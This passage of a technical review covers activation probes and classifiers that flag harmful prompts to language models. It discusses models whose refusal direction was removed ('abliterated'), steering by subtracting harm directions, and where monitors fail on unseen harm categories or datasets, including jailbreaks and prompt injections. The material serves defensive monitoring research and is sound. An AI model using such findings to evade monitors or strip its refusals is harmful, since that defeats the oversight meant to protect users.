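The third study, *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026), did not divide harm into subcategories. It looked for a single harmful-intent direction in each of 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The models were the base, instruction-tuned and "abliterated" versions from four families. Other developers had made the abliterated versions by removing the direction that triggers refusals. The study fitted each direction on 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts. The evaluation also used two more sets of harmful prompts and the harmless XSTest prompts, which sound dangerous.

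Every AdvBench prompt ends with a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt does, so a classifier that used only the final punctuation mark reached an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer stripped final punctuation before taking any measurements. Other differences between the datasets evidently remained, because a randomly chosen direction still reached an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.74, depending on the model, after he chose its sign to fit the data.

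The fitted directions did much better, with a mean AUROC of 0.982. At a 1% false-positive rate, their mean recall was 0.797, so they missed about a fifth of the harmful prompts. Simple mean-difference directions were only 0.007 lower in AUROC but 0.091 lower in recall. The recall figures are imprecise because the threshold depends on the seven or eight highest-scoring of the 750 harmless prompts. For one model, the 95% interval for recall ran from 0.455 to 0.840.

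Removing the refusal direction from a model changed the probes' AUROC by at most 0.003, so the probes were not simply predicting whether the model would refuse. This matters for unseen harms because a model may fail to refuse them.

Llorente-Saguer then compared two ways of pooling a prompt's activations. Max-pooling takes the largest value of each dimension over all tokens, while last-token pooling uses only the final token, after the markers that end the user's turn. On the four instruction-tuned models, the harm directions from the two methods were 73 degrees apart on average, a cosine of about 0.3. Each direction still worked well on activations pooled the other way, with a mean AUROC of 0.983 for the max-pooling direction on last-token activations and 0.940 for the last-token direction on max-pooled activations.

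If activations varied equally in every dimension, an angle of 73 degrees between the two directions would have reduced an AUROC of 0.991 to roughly 0.75. The directions transferred much better than that, so the same angle between a phishing direction and a denial-of-service direction would not show whether a probe for one would detect the other.

Llorente-Saguer's refitting test gives only weak support for his conclusion that the harm signal is concentrated along one direction. He removed the mean-difference direction from the activations and fitted a new one, and mean AUROC dropped to 0.598 with max-pooling and 0.780 with last-token pooling. But removing the mean difference makes the average activations of the harmful and harmless training prompts identical, so the two groups' average scores will be equal along any linear direction. A refit would therefore do badly however many dimensions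 the original signal occupied.

This also explains why his result seems to contradict that of Shah and colleagues, whose second probes remained accurate. Shah and colleagues removed the weight vector of a trained classifier, which generally leaves part of the mean difference in place. Neither experiment measures how many directions carry information about harm.

### Weighing three readings

One interpretation is that these models have a single harm direction and the subcategories are noisy versions of it. Llorente-Saguer's results fit this, since one direction fitted to AdvBench also ranked the harmful prompts of two other benchmarks well. Steering experiments, in which researchers add or subtract a direction while the model is running, fit it too. When Shah and colleagues subtracted their dominant direction, the number of safe answers to 100 harmful prompts rose from 89 to as many as 100,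 so the direction includes something that affects the model's behaviour. However, removing the direction altogether had little effect, raising the number of safe answers only from 89 to 91.

A single direction cannot fully describe how harm categories are arranged in activation space, because the categories are easy to tell apart. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports a linear classifier for ten harm categories that reached a mean AUROC of 0.937, against 0.497 with shuffled labels. The classifier was trained only on harmful prompts, so benign prompts could not have created the differences between categories. Topic alone could have, though, because a classifier can separate requests about drugs from requests about weapons without detecting whether either is harmful.

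Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, tried to find out which it is. For each of CatQA's 11 parent categories, they wrote 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that match in topic and form but differ in intent, such as requests for code for a virus that deletes files and for a tool that backs them up. They computed a direction for each category and a general direction from a mixture of all the categories, then subtracted from each category's direction its component along the general one.

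They added each remainder to a model's activations while the model processed a harmless instruction, then asked it whether the instruction could cause harm. The remainders for hate and harassment and for adult content often changed the answer to yes. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects, and those for malware, fraud and three other categories had little or no effect. The categories ranked in nearly the same order in three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

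This supports the second reading, a shared part plus specific parts, and suggests that the balance between them differs by category. For malware and fraud, most of what the model treats as harmful seems to lie in the shared part, which is mildly encouraging for the cyberattacks probe. For hate speech, a probe that found only the shared part would miss a good deal. Two features of the design make the malware and fraud result less encouraging. The general direction came from all 11 categories, so none was unseen. Park, Jeong and colleagues also kept only pairs whose harmful half the model refused, so their data would exclude any new kind of attack that the model doesn't recognise.

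The third reading is that the common direction is an artefact of the contrast set. This explains the near-perfect alignment in Shah and colleagues' probes better than harm does, and it also casts doubt on more moderate figures. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports directions for 11 kinds of request that models decline, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. Typical cosines were between 0.4 and 0.6. Most of the directions used the same pool of harmless prompts, and in the calculation above unrelated categories have a cosine of 0.5 when g and r are equal, so the average is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The differences between pairs are more informative, because safety refusals grouped together, apart from refusals of requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities, and a shared harmless pool alone would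 not produce that grouping.

The artefact reading can't explain why AUROC on matched prompts rose during Olmo's training, or why directions from early checkpoints failed to control refusals while later ones succeeded. The best supported of the three readings is that harm subcategories have a shared part and parts specific to each. But most studies that report cosines used the same benign set for every subcategory, so there is still no trustworthy estimate of how large the shared part is for harm itself.

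### From geometry to detection

Suppose someone published a cosine of 0.5 between phishing and denial of service, measured against Alpaca, and it came entirely from the position of the Alpaca prompts. With g = r = 1 and the worked model's noise of σ = 0.5, a phishing probe would separate denial-of-service requests from Alpaca prompts with an AUROC of 0.84. The AUROC would fall to 0.50 against administrators' questions about denial of service, which in this example have the same average activation as the attack requests. Even an accurate cosine would therefore predict detection only against the harmless prompts used to compute it.

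The direction measured for a single concept can also differ greatly between layers. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports that self-harm directions from adjacent layers had average cosines of 0.76 to 0.92, while those from the first and last thirds of a network had cosines of only 0.14 to 0.38. Park, Jeong and colleagues found that adding a category's remainder at one layer usually moved activations towards the general harm direction in later layers, even though the remainder was perpendicular to that direction at the layer where they added it. A category-specific signal that a probe misses at layer 10 may therefore have become part of the shared harm signal by layer 20.

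Even with labelled examples of the new harm, Ying and colleagues' weighted cosine predicts transfer less well when the reference direction is a mean difference, as Maruyama and Pace's was. In Ying and colleagues' tests, none of which concerned harm, using a mean difference reduced the share of variation in AUROC that the weighted cosine explained from 98% to 79%.

The angle between two directions also doesn't measure how well a probe performs at a given threshold. Llorente-Saguer applied directions from base models to their instruction-tuned versions. In three of the four model families, the AUROC was within 0.010 of that of the tuned model's own direction. In Gemma-3, instruction tuning had rotated the harm direction by 73 degrees. The base model's direction still had an AUROC of 0.922, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 0.175, against 0.751 for the tuned model's own direction.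 The directions from his two pooling methods were also 73 degrees apart, but there the max-pooling direction lost less than 0.01 of AUROC.

A usable common direction can exist even when pairs of probes have low similarity. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements were close to chance (AUROC of about 0.55) at detecting lies that a model told to agree with its user. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one, including those lies. However, its training data included examples of them, which a developer would not have for an unseen subcategory.

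## Experiments that leave a harm category out of training

A more direct test than comparing angles is to remove one category of harm at a time from the training data, train the probe on the rest and see whether it flags the missing category. Only three studies appear to have done this for probes that detect harmful prompts. Tsatsos left out groups of XSTest prompts. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, did the same and also left out top-level categories of BeaverTails. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports results for a probe trained without a whole class of attack. None removed a subcategory while keeping the rest of its parent category in training, which is the test needed for the denial-of-service example.

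### Held-out groups of XSTest prompts

XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Tsatsos grouped safe and unsafe prompts together if they shared alarming words. Holding out a group therefore tested the probe on new harmful prompts and on harmless ones that a keyword filter would confuse with them.

He trained logistic-regression probes on four base models. Their AUROC, averaged over the eight held-out groups, ranged from 0.878 to 0.931 across the models. A classifier that used only counts of short character sequences in the text averaged 0.728, and the probes scored higher than it did in every group on every model. The probes therefore learned something that applied to new groups and that the spelling of the prompts did not reveal.

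Bosco and Srinivasan obtained a mean of 0.95 with a probe trained on Falcon-Mamba-7B, a language model that passes information between tokens through a running state instead of attention. This probe was a comparison for their main experiment, which tested whether a probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B still works after a rotation maps it into Falcon-Mamba's activation space. Instruction tuning may explain part of the difference from Tsatsos's results, because the probes he trained on instruction-tuned models averaged between 0.899 and 0.951.

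The Falcon-Mamba probe had an AUROC of only 0.78 on discrimination, much lower than its mean of 0.95. Bosco and Srinivasan show the other seven AUROCs only as points on a plot, but the mean implies that they average about 0.97. If the probe's scores were normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.97 would mean catching 63% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, and 0.78 would mean catching 11%.

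The 95% interval for the 0.78 runs from about 0.66 to 0.90 if the category has 25 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, as in Tsatsos's grouping. The probe mapped from Llama scored 0.75 on the same category, so the weakness is probably not specific to one model, although both probes were tested on the same few prompts.

Discrimination may be hard because the probe has to detect both whether the group of people is real and whether the form of discrimination is real. XSTest's unsafe discrimination prompts have a real group and real discrimination, while the safe ones pair a real group with a nonsensical form of discrimination, or a nonsensical group with a real form. Nothing in the other seven prompt groups would train the probe to detect whether a group of people exists.

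Discrimination and privacy are the only two XSTest groups defined by a kind of harm, while requests for violence could appear in several of the others. XSTest therefore provides two tests of whether a probe detects an unseen kind of harm. Privacy was among the seven categories with scores near the maximum, and discrimination was the one where the probe failed.

### Recall on a held-out group

Bosco and Srinivasan also ran a version with few labels and measured recall at a fixed false-positive rate. They fitted a mean-difference direction to between 4 and 64 labelled prompts from seven XSTest categories and tested it on the eighth, repeating this with 15 random draws of labels for each held-out category. They compared this direction with one estimated in Llama from many more labels and then mapped into Falcon-Mamba using the same small set of prompts.

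| Labelled prompts | AUROC, direction fitted in Falcon-Mamba | AUROC, direction mapped from Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 32 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

With 64 labels, the direction fitted in Falcon-Mamba detected 57.9% of the harmful prompts in the held-out category at a 1% false-positive rate and 62.8% at 5%. The mapped direction detected 65.7% and 74.2% at the same false-positive rates.

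These recall figures are better than the AUROC would suggest. Normally distributed scores with an AUROC of 0.87 would give a recall of only 23% at the 1% setting and 48% at the 5% setting. The most likely explanation is that the averages mix categories in which the direction works almost perfectly with one or two in which it hardly works. That would also explain why allowing five times as many false alarms gained only five percentage points, since many of the missed prompts must score well inside the harmless range. (A single XSTest group has so few safe prompts that a 1% limit set within it would permit no false alarms at all, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.)

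The same experiment helps distinguish a shortage of examples from a gap in coverage. When the test prompts came from the distribution the labels covered, four labels were enough for an AUROC of 1.00. On held-out categories, 64 labels reached only 0.87, and the curve was nearly flat from about 24 labels onwards. The worked model predicts this pattern when the number of examples grows but the range of harms does not. Bosco and Srinivasan attribute the mapped direction's advantage to the wider range of categories it draws on.

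### Fourteen near-perfect scores on BeaverTails

Bosco and Srinivasan repeated the leave-one-out test with BeaverTails' 14 harm categories. The probe mapped from Llama reached an AUROC of 1.00. A control whose rotation they had fitted to mismatched prompts scored 0.51, and the mapped probe beat it in all 14 folds. They don't report the Falcon-Mamba probe's scores for individual categories, and say only that harmful and harmless prompts are almost perfectly separable on this data.

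At face value, this is the best result in the literature for unseen harm categories. It would mean that a probe never trained on drug offences or child abuse ranked almost every prompt about them above every harmless one. There are two reasons to discount it.

BeaverTails categories overlap, so removing the items labelled "violence" may leave some violence in the remaining items. Some of the 14 categories therefore may not really have been new to the probe.

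The harmless prompts may also have been easy to distinguish from the harmful ones. Bosco and Srinivasan don't specify them in describing the test, but a perfect score in 14 very different categories suggests that the two classes differ in something simpler than harm. Maruyama and Pace found that even directions from an untrained network separated BeaverTails prompts from ordinary instructions.

In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), five probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test set, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on 70 pairs of closely related harmful and harmless prompts. Each probe wrongly flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless prompts. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026), probes did best at early-to-middle layers when the harmless examples were easy and at much later layers when they were hard, as one would expect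 if a surface cue is enough for the easy version.

The XSTest results are therefore more informative than the BeaverTails ones, even though the scores are lower and the categories less suitable.

### Leaving out every plain harmful request

*When Benchmarks Lie* covers a wider range of attacks. Its 18 public datasets include plain harmful requests (AdvBench and HarmBench), jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and malicious instructions hidden in emails or in the output of software tools. The harmless examples are mostly ordinary emails and instructions. The probe is a logistic regression on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

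The experiment compares two ways of withholding training data. The first leaves out only the dataset used for testing, so a probe tested on AdvBench has still trained on HarmBench. The second leaves out the entire harm category.

| Category | Accuracy, only the test dataset missing | Accuracy, whole category missing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
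| Hidden instructions | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

AdvBench and HarmBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is the same as recall. When neither dataset was in the training data, the probe missed more than half of the plain requests. Accuracy across all categories fell by only 2.6 percentage points, so the failure would have been almost invisible in an average.

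In this report's terms, this experiment holds out a parent category rather than a subcategory. Even that description fits only loosely, because the categories are forms of attack rather than kinds of harm. Training included jailbreaks that use role-play to ask for a dangerous recipe but excluded plain requests for the same recipe. The probe may have learned to recognise role-play and hidden instructions, and failed on the plain requests because they lack these features rather than because their subjects were new.

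The paper's explanation is that AdvBench and HarmBench lie close together in activation space. Their average similarity to each other is 0.625, compared with 0.550 to the other datasets, so each is the best available substitute for the other. But related data did not always help. Accuracy on LLMail, a set of attacks hidden in emails, rose by 9.9 points when the other two datasets of hidden instructions were also left out of training.

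### A text classifier without copyright

The experiment closest to holding out a subcategory tests a classifier that uses no activations from a monitored model. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a small language model to label prompts safe or unsafe and mark the words that make them unsafe. Their dataset, WildGuardMix, assigns unsafe prompts to 16 fairly narrow risk topics. They removed four randomly chosen topics from the training data at once and compared the resulting model with one trained on all the data.

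They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall. Only unsafe prompts have topic labels, so the test set for a topic presumably contains no harmless prompts and precision is 100%. F1 is then 2R/(1 + R), where R is recall, so recall can be calculated from each score.

| Topic | F1, topic in training | F1, topic removed | Implied recall, in training | Implied recall, removed |
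|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 | 77% | 45% |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98% | 98% |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 | 82% | 80% |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 | 97% | 100% |

Islam and Surdeanu call the 62.2 an accuracy in their text and describe it as still reasonable for an unseen topic, but they label it an F1 score in their table. If it is an F1 score, the classifier missed more than half of the copyright prompts. The two copyright scores match 24 and 14 detected prompts out of 31, which supports the F1 reading and shows how small the test was.

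Performance held up well on the other three topics, but the remaining training data included topics similar to each of them. For example, Islam and Surdeanu removed "disseminating false or misleading information" but kept "causing material harm by disseminating misinformation". They also kept cyberattacks and the encouragement of unsafe actions, which both have something in common with fraud and violence. The remaining topics most similar to copyright were probably the two about private and sensitive information, which are not very similar to it.

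Removing the topics this way may have made copyright even harder to detect. Harmless prompts have no topic label, so harmless questions about books and songs probably stayed in the training data after the harmful ones were removed. A classifier could learn from them that requests about creative works are safe. In the worked model, such examples would subtract the new topic's own direction from w and push harmful requests on that topic further below the threshold.

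The test also says nothing about false alarms, since a classifier that flagged every prompt would have scored 100 on all four topics.

A larger text classifier can avoid part of the problem because an operator can describe a new harm to it. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) notes that Llama Guard, a language model that Meta fine-tuned on several harm criteria, generalises to criteria that were not in its training data. Llama Guard receives its criteria as text along with the conversation, so an operator can add a description of denial of service. A linear probe cannot take a description as input, and Alfano and colleagues list probes that can as a goal for future work. For biological weapons, they expect to need new training data and separate evaluations, so they are not relying on their cyber probe to cover another parent category.

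### The missing transfer matrix

No published study appears to report how probes trained on each harm subcategory perform on every other subcategory. Shah and colleagues had already trained 55 CatQA probes and could have tested each on the other 54 subcategories without further training, although with ten prompts per subcategory, each result would have been imprecise.

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) includes a leave-one-category-out test of probes, but its categories are mathematics subjects. For harmfulness, it trains probes on one dataset and tests them on another.

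The nearest equivalent for harm examines how models produce harmful answers, not how probes detect them. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes removing weights from a model based on one harm category, then testing the model on another. The researchers had a language model label every AdvBench prompt with all the categories that applied, kept those in the first category but not the second, and checked by hand that none from the second remained. They cleaned the test prompts in the same way. None of the probe studies describes separating categories this carefully.

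The work concludes that the mechanism is shared across harm types. This makes a common harm signal more plausible, but the mechanism that produces harmful answers may differ from the direction a probe learns from prompts.

### What the failures have in common

Detection clearly failed in three cases: discrimination in XSTest, plain requests in *When Benchmarks Lie*, and copyright in the text classifier. One explanation is that these cases were too far from the harms in training. This fits the plain requests, which the probe detected much better when a similar dataset remained in training, and the contrast between copyright and disinformation. But distance was measured only for the plain requests. For copyright and discrimination, it is easy to decide after seeing the scores that they are far from the other harms.

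Another possibility is that probes and classifiers learn to detect danger, and so miss harms that exist because of a rule. A request to reproduce a chapter of a novel is harmful or harmless depending on who owns the text, and the wording gives little indication of that. Even when copyright prompts were included in training, Islam and Surdeanu's model scored only 47.7 at marking the words that made a copyright prompt unsafe, compared with at least 67 on every other topic.

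*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. It tested 19 text-based safety classifiers on rules taken from more than 150 policy documents, and included harmless examples on the same topics. LlamaGuard 4 had an F1 score of 83.5 on cybersecurity, but only 5.3 on rules from the EU AI Act and 6.0 on rules from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The 3-billion-parameter Granite Guardian scored 85.0, 67.9 and 78.2 on the same three domains. So classifiers can detect violations of legal rules, but one that detects cyberattacks well won't necessarily do so. The study did not control what the classifiers had trained on, so differences in training coverage could explain all of these results.

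Privacy doesn't fit the rule explanation well. Bosco and Srinivasan's probe classified the held-out privacy prompts almost perfectly, even though whether personal information is private depends on rules and expectations, and privacy was the outlier among the harm directions measured in Olmo.

A shortage of examples is the weakest explanation, because it cannot account for a probe that needs four labels on familiar prompts but still falls short with 64 on an unfamiliar category. But some categories are hard even when they are in the training data. Islam and Surdeanu's fully trained model had its lowest F1 on discrimination, 77.4, which implies a recall of about 63%. The same difficulty may partly explain the 0.78 on XSTest. Without the score of a probe trained on discrimination prompts, we cannot tell how much of the shortfall came from leaving them out.

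Denial of service resembles fraud more than copyright on most of these counts. Phishing and malware, which are closely related to it, would stay in training, and the damage is concrete. But a rule does matter in one respect, because flooding a server is an attack if the server belongs to someone else and a load test if it is one's own, and the same commands can be used for both.

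## Experiments that leave whole datasets out of training

When researchers remove one harm category from a dataset, the remaining training data still shares its source, writing style and labelling rules with the test prompts. A deployed probe does not have this advantage, so other experiments leave an entire dataset out of training and test the probe on it.

### How the procedure works

In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, a developer with several datasets of harmful and harmless prompts trains a probe on all but one of them and tests it on the one left out. The developer repeats this, training a new probe each time, until every dataset has been left out once.

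Ordinary cross-validation pools all the datasets and splits the pooled prompts at random, usually into five parts. The training data then includes many prompts from the same dataset as each test prompt. If a probe does much better in cross-validation than on held-out datasets, it was relying on something that prompts from the same dataset share.

A new dataset can differ from the training data without containing a new kind of harm. It may consist of emails where the old ones contained one-line commands, and its creators may have drawn the line between harmful and harmless elsewhere. Its mix of harms will also differ, though each harm may already appear in the training data. For the cyberattacks probe, a new dataset could easily contain more phishing requests in an unfamiliar style and no denial-of-service requests.

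Many datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so AUROC can't be computed on each one separately. Researchers can instead report accuracy at a fixed threshold, which equals recall on an all-harmful dataset and one minus the false-positive rate on an all-harmless one. They can also pool the scores from every round into one AUROC, but this compares scores from different probes. For example, one round's probe might score a harmful prompt 0.4 and a harmless one 0.1, while another round's probe scores a different harmful prompt 0.9 and a different harmless one 0.6. Each probe ranks its own pair correctly, but the pooled AUROC is 0.75 because the harmful prompt at 0.4 scores below the harmless one at 0.6.

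### Near-perfect scores that drop on new datasets

The leave-one-category-out figures in *When Benchmarks Lie* came from a side experiment. Its main experiment held out each dataset in turn. There were 18 datasets, but two were merged because they shared a password-guarding task. In four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, AUROC was above 0.99 in cross-validation, while pooled AUROC on held-out datasets was between 0.829 and 0.920. The paper reports a gap of 8.0 to 16.5 points, depending on the model.

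Six of the datasets come with official test sets, which allows a comparison for each one. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, using somewhat different samples in the two columns:

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, hijacked instructions and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
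| Qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-play and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Ordinary emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Manipulated context and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Attempts to override instructions and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The Enron row shows false alarms. The probe flagged 0.8% of Enron emails as malicious when other Enron emails were in its training data, and 17.4% when none were. Deepset is hard for the probe even when it is in the training data, so its novelty explains little of the low score in the right column.

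The make-up of the collection helps to explain the high cross-validation scores. Six of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. The datasets' sizes and class proportions imply that a classifier which recognised only a prompt's source, and always guessed that source's majority label, would be right about 90% of the time. A linear classifier trained to name the dataset from Llama's activations was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among 18. Single-class datasets can't be the full explanation, however, because the average drop in accuracy was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both classes.

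Recall can differ widely between datasets that contain the same type of request. The probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench when HarmBench was in the training data, and 42.8% of HarmBench when AdvBench was in the training data. Unfamiliar subjects may explain some of that difference, but recall also depended on where the activations were read. Reading them a few tokens later, just before the model's reply, raised recall on HarmBench to 65.0% but lowered it from 71.4% to 29.1% on LLMail, which contains attacks hidden in emails.

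At a 3% false-positive rate, Llama Guard caught 97.4% of the plain harmful requests and the probe caught 63.9%, so these prompts can be detected. However, Meta trained Llama Guard for this kind of content, and nobody checked how closely its training data resembled the two benchmarks.

*When Benchmarks Lie* tests seven remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight and training the probe to ignore the source. Their average effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. The largest loss came from deleting the 16 directions in activation space that best identified the dataset. This raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points but lowered it by 34.4 on InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools. Deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore also helps to identify attacks, as expected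 when one dataset supplies most examples of one kind of attack.

### Features that lose their weight

To find out which parts of a classifier depend on one dataset, the same work uses a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries from a very long list of features, in the hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. The one for Llama has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active at any token. A linear classifier on these features has one weight per feature, and the retention of feature j is

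r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

where w_j is its weight after training on everything and w_j^(−i) its weight after training without dataset i. If a feature has a weight of 2 in the full classifier and 0.1 when Mosscap is missing, its retention is at most 0.05.

*When Benchmarks Lie* calls a feature a dataset shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By that standard, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts in Llama and 44% in Gemma. The cut-off is arbitrary, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 raises Llama's share from 14% to 56%.

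Some of these features may also not deserve to be called shortcuts. Mosscap supplies nearly all the password-extraction attacks in the collection, so a feature that responds to attempts to extract a password would lose its weight when Mosscap is left out, even if it represents that attack perfectly. In the worked model, it would belong to the specific part c_k, which is real evidence of one harm but useless for detecting the others. Retention identifies weights that depend on one dataset, but it doesn't distinguish superficial cues from harm-specific ones.

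Deleting the 14 shortcuts found in Llama changed mean AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried the same information. So the measure can diagnose individual features but does not explain the 8-point gap.

### Twenty-nine datasets and five probe designs

A better probe might close some of the gap. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) tested five probe designs on Llama-3.1-8B with 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts. It is more an extension of *When Benchmarks Lie* than an independent check, since Fomin also wrote that earlier paper and the two share many datasets.

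Two of the designs are linear probes. The other three pass every token of the user's message through a small neural network and differ in how they combine the results. One takes a plain average, another (an attention probe) takes a weighted average with learned weights, and the third (MultiMax) keeps the highest values.

| Probe | Mean AUROC | Mean recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.814 | 38.9% |
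| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 44.3% |
| Neural network, plain average | 0.844 | 40.6% |
| Neural network, attention | 0.918 | 46.3% |
| Neural network, MultiMax | 0.879 | 44.3% |

These averages cover the seven held-out datasets that contain both classes. In cross-validation, the last-token linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998 and a recall of 97.4%. David and colleagues reset the threshold on each held-out dataset to keep false positives at 1%, so the drop in recall to 38.9% comes from worse ranking. A developer who had to keep the old threshold could get even worse results.

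Performance depended more on which dataset was held out than on the probe design. Average accuracy at a fixed threshold, weighted by dataset size, ranged from 77.5% to 82.1% across designs. For any one design, accuracy varied between datasets with a standard deviation of 25 to 30 percentage points. At a 1% false positive rate, the last-token probe's recall was 93.5% on SafeGuard and 2.4% on BIPIA, a set of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables.

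No probe design did best on every dataset. The last-token linear probe caught all the InjecAgent attacks, while MultiMax caught 6.6% of them. On HarmBench, MultiMax caught 68.2% and the linear probe 43.0%. All five designs flagged at least 97% of APIGen-MT as malicious, although it is a collection of harmless conversations in which an assistant uses software tools. A developer who picked the probe with the best average would have had little idea how it would do on the next dataset.

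### A favourable result from synthetic training data

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic. Its probe is meant to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences, whether or not anyone intends harm.

McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write the training data in two steps. It first described pairs of situations with the same topic and the same kind of people, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. It then wrote messages that someone in each situation might send, varying the length, tone, style and language. This produced about 8,000 messages on more than 40 topics, from cybersecurity to pets. The researchers removed ambiguous messages and those with words that gave the label away too easily.

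McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical reports, doctors' conversations with patients, social media posts about mental health, and prompts people wrote to provoke harmful answers. Mean AUROC on these datasets was 0.916, compared with more than 0.99 on new synthetic messages. They call this "robust generalization". At a 1% false-positive rate, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best prompted or fine-tuned language model caught 55%. They conclude that probes with such low recall should pass cases on for further checks and shouldn't block users on their own.

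The researchers had selected the attention probe for its scores on development samples from four of the six sources, so the other two sources are a cleaner test. AUROC was 0.90 on Aya Redteaming. On the mental health posts, the probes did worse than nearly all the language models they were compared with.

### Why the optimistic and pessimistic results agree

The two accounts report similar numbers but draw different conclusions. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Llama-3.1-8B's AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. In the high-stakes study, AUROC fell from above 0.99 to 0.916. David and colleagues' attention probe had an AUROC of 0.918 on held-out datasets, and its recall of 46% is close to McKenzie and colleagues' 43%. An AUROC near 0.91 is good compared with small text classifiers that need far more compute to run, but poor compared with a cross-validation score of 0.996.

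The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the tests were not equally hard. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data for the high-stakes probe, so the labelling rule never changed, whereas the datasets in *When Benchmarks Lie* came with labels from many creators. McKenzie and colleagues also dropped test cases that GPT-4o placed in the middle of its scale or labelled with low confidence. Human annotators agreed with the remaining labels 87% of the time overall and 75% of the time on Aya Redteaming.

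The target was also easier, because a probe can detect high-stakes situations without telling attackers from defenders, which a misuse monitor has to do. An attacker planning to flood a hospital's website and an administrator trying to keep it running are both in a high-stakes situation. One of the high-stakes training messages is from someone worried that a security demonstration might disrupt a whole network.

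But breadth probably helped. About 8,000 synthetic messages gave roughly the same AUROC on outside data as 105,000 prompts from existing datasets. Because GPT-4o wrote a low-stakes counterpart for each high-stakes situation, the topic of a message revealed little about its label. The synthetic data therefore combined many training subcategories with matched benign examples, and in the worked model both shrink the specific part of w. Breadth also meant that some of the outside data was on familiar subjects, since the synthetic messages covered medicine. They did not cover psychological harm, the domain of the mental health posts on which the probes did badly. Nobody has varied breadth, matching and target separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

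McKenzie and colleagues also found that as few as 32 labelled examples from the new source improved the probe, but a developer has no such examples for an unseen subcategory.

### Class means and optimised boundaries

How much performance a probe loses on a new dataset may depend on how it chooses its direction, as well as on the breadth of its training data. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) compared methods on nine models and seven safety benchmarks, leaving one benchmark out of training at a time.

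Two of their methods score each layer and combine the scores with a final logistic regression. They differ only in how they score a layer. One uses the difference between the class means, and the other uses a boundary fitted by logistic regression. Geometry-Lite scores each layer by the prompt's distance from the two class means, its distance from the nearest training prompts of each class, and its position relative to a fitted boundary. It then condenses the scores across layers into 39 numbers, such as the share of layers that place the prompt on the harmful side, and uses them to classify the prompt.

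With all seven benchmarks in training, the class-mean method had an AUROC of 0.911 and the optimised boundaries had 0.954. When the test benchmark was left out, both fell to 0.889. Geometry-Lite fell from 0.955 to 0.898, and the best single layer, which is closest to an ordinary linear probe, fell from 0.941 to 0.842.

| Benchmark left out | Class means | Optimised boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.733 | 0.767 |
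| ToxicChat | 0.877 | 0.799 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.906 | 0.900 |
| JBB-Behaviors | 0.937 | 0.871 |
| XSTest | 0.979 | 0.990 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.920 | 0.965 |
| DoNotAnswer | 0.868 | 0.933 |

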